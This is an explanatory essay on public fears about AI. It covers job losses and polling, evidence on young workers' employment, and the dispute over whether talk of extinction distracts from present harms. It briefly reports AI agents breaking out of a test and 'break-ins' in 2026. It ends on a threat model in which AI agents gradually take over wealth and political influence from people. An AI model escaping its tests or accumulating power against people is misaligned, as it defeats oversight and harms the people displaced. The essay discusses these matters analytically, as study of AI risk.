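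Hollywood's writers were the first large group of workers to strike with language models as a major issue. About 11,500 members of their union, the Writers Guild of America, went on strike on 2 May 2023, and the strike lasted nearly five months. Much of the dispute was about pay from streaming and the size of writing teams. The union had also asked the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts, but the studios had instead offered yearly meetings to discuss new technology.

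Beyond being replaced outright, the writers worried that studios would use AI to pay them less. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, so a studio could have had a chatbot produce a bad first draft and then hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate. The contract that ended the strike prevented this. Under its terms, studios cannot treat AI output as a writer's work or as source material, and they must tell writers when material they provide is AI output. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but a studio cannot require it. The two sides left open whether studios could train AI on old scripts. Few other office workers could have won similar terms, because most American programmers and office staff have no union.

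Polls show that more graduates began to worry about losing their jobs to technology at about this time. *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, by the American polling company Gallup, reports that 22% of workers in August 2023 worried that technology would soon make their jobs obsolete, up from between 13% and 17% in 2017 to 2021. Nearly all of the rise came from workers with a college degree, among whom the share who worried went from 8% to 20%. Among workers without a degree, it stayed at about 24%.

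Lydia Saad, who directs Gallup's American social research, called ChatGPT "the obvious catalyst", as Axios' *New office lingo* (2023) reports. She is probably right, although Gallup had last asked the question in August 2021 and so cannot tell exactly when the change happened. Gallup found no significant rise in workers' worries about layoffs, lower wages, shorter hours, lost benefits or jobs moving overseas, which a general fear about the economy would probably have raised too.

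The share of workers who feared becoming obsolete then changed little until 2026, when it jumped seven points in a year to 27%, the highest Gallup has recorded (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). This time it rose among workers with and without degrees. Among workers under 45, 34% were worried, compared with 19% of older workers, according to dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology*. In 2017 and 2018 the two age groups had been about equally worried.

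### Other people's jobs

Americans are much more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. The Pew Research Center asks whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. These are the shares who answered "fewer", from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026):

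| Group | 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 64% | 71% |
| Democrats | 58% | 75% |
| Republicans | 70% | 68% |
| Aged 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| Aged 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| Aged 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| Aged 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

Only 5% expected more jobs in either year. Other polls show a similar trend. In March 2026, 70% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University said AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points in a year (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). AI experts were less gloomy. When Pew surveyed them in 2024, only 39% expected fewer jobs.

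Democrats and Republicans have swapped places on the question, almost entirely because Democrats changed their minds. Pew does not give a reason. Education may be part of it, since the Democratic Party now attracts more graduates than the Republican Party does, and fear of obsolescence grew most among graduates after 2021. Trump's enthusiasm for the AI industry may also have put Democrats off it. Either explanation could account for some of the 17-point rise, but education seems less likely to explain such a large change in only two years, especially since workers without degrees also became more worried.

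The numbers are lower when pollsters ask people about their own jobs. In a Gallup survey from early 2026, 18% of employees thought AI or automation was likely to eliminate their job within five years, and 23% thought so at organisations that had adopted AI, according to SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work*. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that June, 53% of Americans said they were worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*. The Reuters/Ipsos question is easier to agree with because it covers the whole household and asks whether people are worried about job loss, not whether they think it is likely.

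People can expect fewer jobs overall and feel fairly safe in their own without contradicting themselves. If AI eliminated one job in ten over 20 years, the 71% would be right and most of them would still be working. The difference may also be partly wishful thinking. Gallup's evidence suggests that first-hand experience of AI does not relieve the worry. Makridis found in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as people who used it a few times a month or year. Frequent users may see more clearly what AI can do, or they may work in the occupations where it does the most.

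Pessimism about jobs extends beyond America. In 2026 Pew surveyed 37 countries and found that more people overall expected AI to reduce jobs than to add them (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

### Both fears in one poll

Whether disaster for humankind or job loss appears to be the more common fear can depend on which polls are compared. In 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could put humankind's future at risk, more than the 53% who later worried about a job in their household. But Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the same pollsters found 71% were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently".

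The ABC News poll of October 2026 is a better guide because it asked about both dangers in the same form. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited panel and asked how great a risk there was of various consequences as AI grows. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the shares who called each one a "high risk":

| Possible consequence | High risk |
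|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The 32-point difference between jobs and extinction is far too large to be due to chance. Still, a third of adults called human extinction a high risk, about as many as saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier (34%).

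Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, by 40% to 24%, with independents at 34%. Majorities of all three groups, and of every age and income group, saw a high risk to jobs. The parties were also closer on Pew's question about jobs, at seven points apart. But the party gap on extinction depends on how strong an answer one counts. In the September poll for *Politico*, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to figures in The Blaze. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk brings the totals to 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters.

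The evidence on age is weaker. Young adults are now more likely than the oldest to expect fewer jobs, and young workers worry more about becoming obsolete. They are also more pessimistic about AI in general. 65% of people under 30 told Ipsos that AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. But it is unclear whether they are more afraid of extinction, because the two 2023 polls that broke this fear down by age gave opposite results.

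A person can reasonably think one danger is more likely than another and still take both seriously, because a risk depends on how bad something would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AI will put ten million Americans out of work and a 1% chance that it will kill all 340 million. Multiplying each chance by the number of people affected gives an expected loss of 8 million jobs and 3.4 million lives. Most people would consider the expected loss of life worse, even though the deaths will probably never happen.

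This calculation is weak because nobody knows whether the chance of extinction is 1%. If it is 0.01%, the expected loss is 34,000 lives, and unemployment looks like the bigger problem. Estimates of job losses are rough too, but economists can compare them with employment records and earlier waves of automation. Extinction has no comparable record, and even AI researchers give different answers when the question is worded differently.

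As in the *Politico* poll, some of the people who chose "high risk" may think extinction is unlikely but still far too likely. Others evidently mean that it will probably happen. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026 in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

Only 6% of those voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of the whole sample thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2 points of the 27% who thought extinction likely, or roughly 7% of that group, barely more than among voters as a whole. Perhaps the others answered a strange question without much conviction, thought extinction was far off, or saw no candidate who could prevent it. Calling something likely in a poll is therefore poor evidence that it affects how someone votes.

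Fear for jobs enters politics more easily, since a voter worried about AI taking her job can name jobs or the economy as her main issue. Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears also suggests that people worry about the economy as a whole. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, AI "hurting the economy" ranked seventh in 2026, and AI replacing people at work was in the top 25. AI harming the political process ranked third, just behind another world war.

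The two fears often go together. In September 2026, CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. This could mean that one worry leads to the other, or that some people dislike AI and give the negative answer to every question. Either way, the finding suggests that the public is not divided into one camp worried about work and another worried about survival, even if the experts on each side are rivals.

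### What has happened to jobs so far

The study that has worried people most is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by three Stanford researchers. It uses payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers, to track employment by age and occupation, with measures of exposure to AI that include the one by Eloundou and colleagues. The latest revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers the period up to June 2026 and finds no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

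The 19% is a gap between two groups. If 1,000 young people held exposed jobs at the start, and employment in less exposed jobs then grew by 5%, keeping pace would mean 1,050 young people in exposed jobs. A 19% gap would leave about 850. Employers could reach 850 without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer young people as others left or aged out of the group. Some of the missing 200 might have found jobs in other occupations.

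Brynjolfsson and his colleagues first reported the pattern in August 2025, when the gap was 13%, and critics immediately offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising rates sharply in March 2022, and software companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, depend more than most on low rates. The Stanford researchers had tried to allow for this by comparing different workers at the same company in the same month. That comparison removes the effect if high rates make a company cut all its hiring, but not if the company cuts junior programmers first because they are the easiest to do without.

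The critics' strongest evidence is timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles to measure how long graduates took to find a first job. Those who graduated from 2022 onwards took longer to get jobs with high exposure to language models, but the deterioration began months before ChatGPT's launch, so ChatGPT cannot have caused the early part of it. ChatGPT could still have worsened an existing slump, and the Stanford gap kept widening after the Federal Reserve began to cut rates in September 2024.

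Remote work is another possible cause. Most jobs that a language model can help with can be done from home, and beginners learn less when their colleagues are elsewhere. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large company and found that junior engineers received more comments on their code when they sat near their team. If remote work makes beginners slower to train, employers may prefer experienced people, which would produce the same age pattern as AI. The first version of the Stanford study found that the gap remained when it left out occupations suited to remote work. This suggests that remote work doesn't explain the whole gap, though it could still explain part of it.

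Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed. Still, if AI had closed off a large share of graduate jobs, more graduates would probably be out of work.

Results from elsewhere are similarly mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the report Bengio agreed to lead after Bletchley, cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. But a British study found that firms highly exposed to AI had slowed hiring, especially of junior staff. Freelancers felt the effects early. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Demand for freelance translation and writing later fell sharply, while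 demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

The evidence that language models have reduced work is clearest in freelance writing, because customers can switch to AI from one job to the next and the drop came soon after ChatGPT's launch. However, freelance writing is a small part of the labour market. AI has probably contributed to the widening gap for young employees, but how much is still unknown.

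### Warnings from executives, replies from economists

In May 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In June Andy Jassy told Amazon's staff to expect a smaller corporate workforce, and Jim Farley of Ford said AI would replace "literally half" of America's white-collar workers. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said AI could fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

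Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most AI chips, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and argued that more productive companies hire more people. Executives on both sides had a commercial interest in their position. The claim that software can replace half of a company's staff is a strong sales pitch for the software, and Huang had reason to fear regulation that might slow his sales.

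Layoffs are weak evidence for the warnings about job losses. CNA reports that in May 2026 the software company Intuit told staff it would cut 17% of its workforce, partly to concentrate on AI. A company that spends heavily on AI may cut staff to pay for it before AI can do any of their work. Blaming AI also sounds better to investors than admitting that the company hired too many people.

Economists have mostly replied that if the effects are large, they should be visible by now. In October 2025 researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations in America had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's launch than in the years after computers and the internet spread, and that some of the change had begun before the launch. The unemployment rate was 4.1% when Gallup published its figures on obsolescence in September 2026, far below Amodei's 10%.

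Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, had argued earlier that year that the effect would remain small for a decade. He started with a version of the exposure estimates by Eloundou and colleagues, which implied that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks. He then used a study of computer vision to estimate that companies would find it profitable to automate only 23% of those tasks within ten years. That leaves about 4.6% of all tasks. With average cost savings of about 14% on each, productivity would rise by less than 0.7% in total over the decade.

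Each step makes sense, but the answer depends heavily on the 23%. Acemoglu took that figure from systems that companies had to build and train for a particular job, such as inspecting food in a bakery. A language model can do many jobs with no new training, and using one has become far cheaper since he wrote. If companies found it profitable to automate 80% of the exposed tasks, the same method would give a figure of about 16% of all tasks.

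Past forecasts are a reason to doubt the executives too. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would be better than them at reading scans. AI did become good at finding many kinds of abnormality, but hospitals still employ radiologists and often struggle to recruit enough of them. Reading images is only part of the job, and faster reading has made scans easier to order. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly. He had made a fair guess about how well AI would read scans, but was wrong to conclude that hospitals should stop training radiologists. People make the same mistake when they read Goldman Sachs's figure of 300 million as a count of redundancies.

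The radiologists' experience is less reassuring if AI can eventually do the rest of their job. In their combined forecast of December 2024, AI researchers did not expect AI to be able to do every occupation's work until 2098, but unemployment could rise severely long before then. Amodei's prediction runs to 2030, and the systems companies are now adopting can finish much longer tasks than those available when he made it. Employment records from 2023 to 2026 mostly cover workplaces where people used chatbots as assistants, so they cannot rule out larger losses once employers learn to hand over whole projects to AI.

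## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Polls suggest that people can fear for their jobs and for human survival at the same time. But many researchers who study AI's current harms think that talk of extinction crowds out concern about lost work, biased decisions and misinformation. This claim caused some of the angriest exchanges about AI in 2023.

Experiments have since provided strong evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. The evidence on news coverage, research funding and law is much more limited. Most of it also counts against the claim, but the Bletchley Park summit is an important exception.

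### The claim and its authors

Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors replied to the pause letter within days. Their statement, published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, said it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They argued that companies were already exploiting workers and taking other people's data, while synthetic media spread prejudice and a few people gained more power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their systems produced.

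They also complained that the letter addressed none of these harms. This was a little unfair, because the letter asked about propaganda and recommended watermarks for synthetic media, which they also supported. Their better point was that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the machine seem to blame, when a company built it and chose to sell it.

The worry predates ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo raised a version of it in the journal *Nature* in 2016. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews from August 2022, also reports a concern that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from pressing issues.

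The claim reached a much larger audience in June 2023, when a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main reasons. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for powerful AI, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. In a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender argue that the real threat is harms such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. A University of Washington news release, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, describes a paper by academic ethicists that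 criticises tech leaders for predicting disaster. The release also criticises reporters who invite those predictions.

The strongest version of the argument starts from the limited supply of attention, money, skilled researchers and parliamentary time. Extinction makes ordinary harms look trivial by comparison, as BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) complains, so newspapers and ministers turn to extinction. Companies have no reason to object, because a debate about future machines costs them less than rules for the products they already sell. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) adds that the neglected harms fall disproportionately on marginalised communities, who have the least say in the debate.

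Attention is limited, but that does not prove that talk of extinction draws it away from AI's present harms. Time spent on extinction could come from subjects that have nothing to do with AI, and someone who starts reading about AI because of a frightening headline may go on to read about facial recognition. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* uses the argument from limited attention partly to warn that talk of extinction draws attention from other problems, such as climate change and pandemics.

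Some executives also argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, had called debates about extinction an absurd use of the public's time. Executives can resist rules for current products by pointing to future risks, and rules for future products by pointing to present harms.

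### A factual claim and a judgement

People who call talk of extinction a distraction often mean both that it takes attention from present harms and that extinction deserves less attention than it gets. The first claim is about cause and effect, while the second depends on how likely extinction is. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible will consider any time spent on it wasted, even if present harms get as much attention as before.

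Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, attacks the *Nature* editorial on the second point in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Like Bengio, he argues that even an unlikely disaster deserves attention if it would be bad enough. He uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, as a rough standard, and says that a technology that might kill everyone should be at least that safe. The 5% chance that the median AI researcher gave in 2023 is 500,000 times higher than that accident rate.

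The comparison is crude, because airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and humanity may build superhuman AI only once. It also relies on the 5% figure, which is shaky, but Price's argument would hold even if the true risk were a small fraction of that. It is a good reason not to dismiss extinction, though it does not settle how to divide a budget between extinction and biased hiring software. Price accepts that time and money are finite, but he would rather have one community work on both problems. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), published in TIME, takes the same position.

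Other academics have defended the editorial's priorities. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that after 60 years of warnings there was still no sign of AI improving itself or strategically pursuing the wrong goals, while job losses and concentrated power were plain to see. This argument was fair, but the evidence changed within a year. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, and METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Neither event shows that extinction is likely, but there are now some signs of the kind the paper said were missing.

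### Do people worry less about present harms?

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from February, May and June 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants, all Americans except for 1,500 Britons in the second.

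Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much impact it would have.

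The headlines about extinction did make people take extinction more seriously. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. If the distraction claim were right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. These are the differences from the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment to ask | June 2024 |
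|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are increases. The sixth, a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, is the only sign of distraction in the main results. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of the usual threshold for significance.

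They asked the question again in June with more people, and the fall did not recur. Their figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the June result is compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but hardly with one of 0.42. The evidence for the increases is not very strong either, since only the February increase is clearly significant after the correction. The experiments are therefore better evidence that extinction headlines do not reduce concern about present problems than that they increase it.

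Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. This fits the polls, in which more Americans see a high risk to jobs than to human survival, after more than three years of warnings about both.

### What the experiments leave open

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions immediately after participants read five headlines, which takes a minute or two. Years of coverage could have a different effect. The control group had also lived through the open letters and front pages about extinction in 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of a little more extinction news on people who had already seen a lot of it. If the earlier coverage had distracted people from present harms, it would have distracted both groups, and comparing them would not show this.

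Although earlier rounds included a ranking and a petition, the published test of the distraction claim relies on separate ratings, so participants did not have to choose between dangers. A person can rate two dangers eight out of ten and still write to her senator about only one. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they were not a random sample of either country. This matters more for estimates of the overall level of worry than for comparisons between groups.

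Legislators have limited time, editors have limited space and foundations have limited money, so they may have to give up one subject to take up another, even if their private concern about both is unchanged. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the question open for funding, expertise and regulation. Hoes was similarly cautious, telling the University of Zurich that talk of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

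### News coverage and public interest

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish news articles by the kind of risk they argued for, and found that after ChatGPT's launch, articles about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks increased more modestly. We would expect the opposite if talk of extinction had crowded present harms out of the news. Most articles made no argument about risk at all.

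Extinction was also a small part of the news elsewhere. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries and found that journalists wrote most about risks to society, followed by legal risks and risks to people's rights. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead of environmental ones. Talk of extinction may therefore have drawn attention away from environmental harms, but there is less reason to think it did so for discrimination.

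These studies count articles, but a front-page interview with Hinton has more influence than a paragraph about biased software on page 14. Vague warnings could also distract from present harms. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to find words that evoke particular situations, such as warning someone or being at risk. The share of articles with at least one such reference to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after the launch, and the share of language about warnings tripled. References to unspecified "AI risks" also became more common. A reader of those articles might come away alarmed without learning about any harm that a government could address.

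Product news may take more space away from present harms than warnings of extinction such as Hinton's do. In British coverage from 2018, nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, announcement or initiative, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures predate ChatGPT, so the balance may have changed since.

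Public interest in the critics themselves did not fall either. Grunewald's 2023 review, which Swoboda and colleagues rely on, found that Google searches for most of the researchers and organisations working on present harms were at least as common after that spring's warnings about extinction as before. Bender and Narayanan also gained Twitter followers faster after the warnings. Grunewald also estimated how searches for extinction affected searches for other topics. Most effects were too small to tell from zero, but among the exceptions, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose and interest in copyright fell.

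Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, admits that this estimate is weak. It assumes that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search. That cannot be quite right, since an open letter or a Senate hearing would raise interest in several topics at once. Searches for copyright also cover far more than AI.

### Money and researchers

Evidence on funding comes mostly from a few grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. That month it also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, a higher yearly rate than in 2021. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without a timetable.

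Grants take months to arrange, so some of this money may reflect decisions from before the spring of 2023. The grants also cannot show whether the critics would have received even more without the talk of extinction, or whether the publicity helped them. Work on extinction risk can take money from work on present harms only if the same donors would fund either, and nobody seems to have studied how donors choose.

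A separate part of the *Nature* argument concerns commercial investment. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and pictures, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the new worry about extinction, so one need not have caused the other. This explanation is much more likely, since investors could see millions of people using the product. But Risto Uuk, the paper's second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so their reply is not neutral.

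Even less is known about whether concern about extinction draws researchers away from present harms. A student who chooses to study how to control superhuman AI might otherwise have studied discrimination, but she might also have gone to work for a bank. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* finds that the two fields work in isolation from each other and attributes this partly to the dispute over distraction. The fields often study closely related problems under different names. Ethics researchers want AI systems to be transparent, for example, while safety researchers work on interpretability, which means finding out how a model reaches its answers. If a method helps with both, a researcher who chooses one field still contributes to the other.

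Some papers argue for cooperation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the two literatures and finds outright confrontation in some papers, while others argue that safety must include social harms. It cites a proposal by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas that the two sides work together on selected policies while keeping their different views.

### Laws and summits

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, signed at the height of the debate over extinction, covers bias, fraud, privacy and the displacement of workers as well as safety tests. This suggests that talk of extinction had not led the government to neglect present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had argued that month that talk of hypothetical dangers shifted resources and legislative attention away from present harms, but she called the order "quite comprehensive".

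California is an even clearer case of lawmakers paying attention to present harms. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills about current problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic harm. Swoboda and colleagues note that he objected partly because the bill concentrated on the largest models and ignored the dangers of smaller, specialised ones.

The Bletchley summit is the best evidence for the distraction claim. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The declaration barely mentioned employment. The British organisers said beforehand that they did not mean to minimise bias or job losses, but that existing international bodies and national governments could deal with those better. This defence is reasonable up to a point, because it makes sense for an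 international summit to start with problems that no country can solve alone.

But some present harms cross borders too. DAIR's list includes workers traumatised by filtering what AI systems produce, and a company can easily send that work abroad. Any one government would struggle to protect those workers, and they had no roundtable. The organisers deliberately gave most of the ministers' two days to extinction and other catastrophes. It is much less certain that this set back efforts to address present harms afterwards, because the declaration was not binding and the Paris summit put jobs back on the agenda.

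When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, its safety tests and its measures on bias and work both lost their legal basis. This also fits poorly with the idea that extinction risk and present harms compete for attention, since a government that dislikes regulating AI can neglect both.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but allow that there may be some trade-offs. Removing prejudice from a training set, for example, may do nothing to prevent a later system from escaping control. An agency with ten inspectors would have to decide how many should check for prejudice and how many for the risk of losing control.

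### Do warnings of extinction move people at all?

Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that most people are unmoved by talk of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes, which were jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

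They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person saw four of the messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each message came up about three times per person. If a message about jobs appeared 1,000 times and people chose it as most compelling 400 times and least compelling 150 times, its score would be (400 − 150) / 1,000, or +0.25. A negative score means people chose the message as least compelling more often than most compelling. People have to choose between messages, so they can't rate everything as very important, as they can in an ordinary poll.

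Of the six themes in the message test, jobs came first, children also did very well, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was worst or second worst in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to imagine a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, but reply that nuclear war was not abstract to people who remembered Hiroshima or the bombing of their own cities. That may be right, but the message test measured preferences and did not examine any of these explanations.

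Because the method ranks messages against one another, one theme must come last even if all six are persuasive. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and better writing might have raised the score for existential risk. The respondents came from online panels and did not have to sign or send anything.

The authors work in advocacy, at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want the public to demand regulation. They have a professional interest in finding a message that works, but they consider the risk of extinction real, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail.

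Caring about jobs does not always lead to political action. In the group's discussions with members of the public, people who worried about work rarely saw it as a political matter and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Children's safety had broader political appeal, and searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. The ranking might be different now, because the tests came before the break-ins of 2026, which gave people a recent example of AI agents out of control.

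If extinction messages move so few people, they are unlikely to distract many. But Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that officials and organised interests mostly decide what happens on issues the public does not treat as a priority. Their attention matters most to the distraction claim, and the experiments did not include them.

### How much of the claim survives

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is one of the few people in this dispute to have publicly changed his mind. The day after the extinction statement came out, he and two co-authors argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that signatories who thought current systems might kill everyone should be shutting down their data centres. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results in April 2025, he wrote that he had been wrong to believe that talk of extinction distracts from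 present harms, and that he had changed his mind over a year earlier. He thought the claim was wrong about political campaigns as well as individual opinion, because safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work despite being generally unwilling to cooperate.

The evidence supports him on individual opinion. Three experiments provide strong, though not conclusive, evidence against the simple version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or jobs. The claim that policymakers stopped dealing with present harms is also wrong for the Biden order and for California. Extinction did, however, take up most of the time at one prominent summit, and vague warnings can take up space in an article that could have described a particular harm.

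Few studies have tested whether talk of extinction has changed where researchers work, which grants foundations refuse or what legislators do. Comparing the applications that a large foundation accepted and rejected before and after 2023 would be a better test than another public survey.

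## Are losing work and losing control two problems or one?

Some people who worry about extinction think AI's threat to jobs and its threat to human survival are mostly the same problem. They expect that people who can't compete with machines for work will also lose money, land and political influence to the machines, and perhaps eventually the means to stay alive. People who argue about whether one threat distracts from the other usually assume instead that the two are separate problems competing for attention.

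Losing work and losing control are partly the same problem, because both come from AI that can do almost everything better than people. But either could happen without the other, and most remedies for one would do little about the other. Unions, churches and AI safety groups still found enough in common to sign the same documents in 2026.

### From lost wages to lost influence

The argument that the two problems are one starts by assuming that companies will build AI that does everything better than people, turn it into agents that act independently, and fail to give those agents human aims. People usually get what they want without violence. They earn and spend wages, invest, form alliances, persuade others and take part in politics. More capable agents could beat them at all of these, so the agents might not need to seize power violently and kill everyone, as they do in the usual story.

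Suppose an accountant loses her job and salary to an AI agent that works for less. Other agents make better investments than she does, so her savings buy a shrinking share of everything. Others lobby for laws that suit them better than her. Nobody has attacked her, but she has less and less say over how the world uses its resources, including the ones she needs to live.

Unemployment would then be only the most visible part of a wider loss of influence. If people lost only their jobs, the upheaval would be terrible, but they could use their votes and property to recover. But it would be odd if people were too incompetent to employ, yet could still outwit the machines that replaced them when it came to politics.

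This version depends heavily on the agents having the wrong aims. If they wanted what people want, they would use what they gained to benefit people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to do without that assumption in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe how people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, politics and culture, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

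Their central claim is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of the economy and consumer spending about 70%. Companies grow and sell coffee because workers have wages to spend on it. If companies paid for AI instead of workers, less of that money would reach people, and the most profitable customers might be other AI-run businesses that want computing power rather than coffee. A manager who kept human staff out of kindness would lose business to competitors that replaced theirs with AI.

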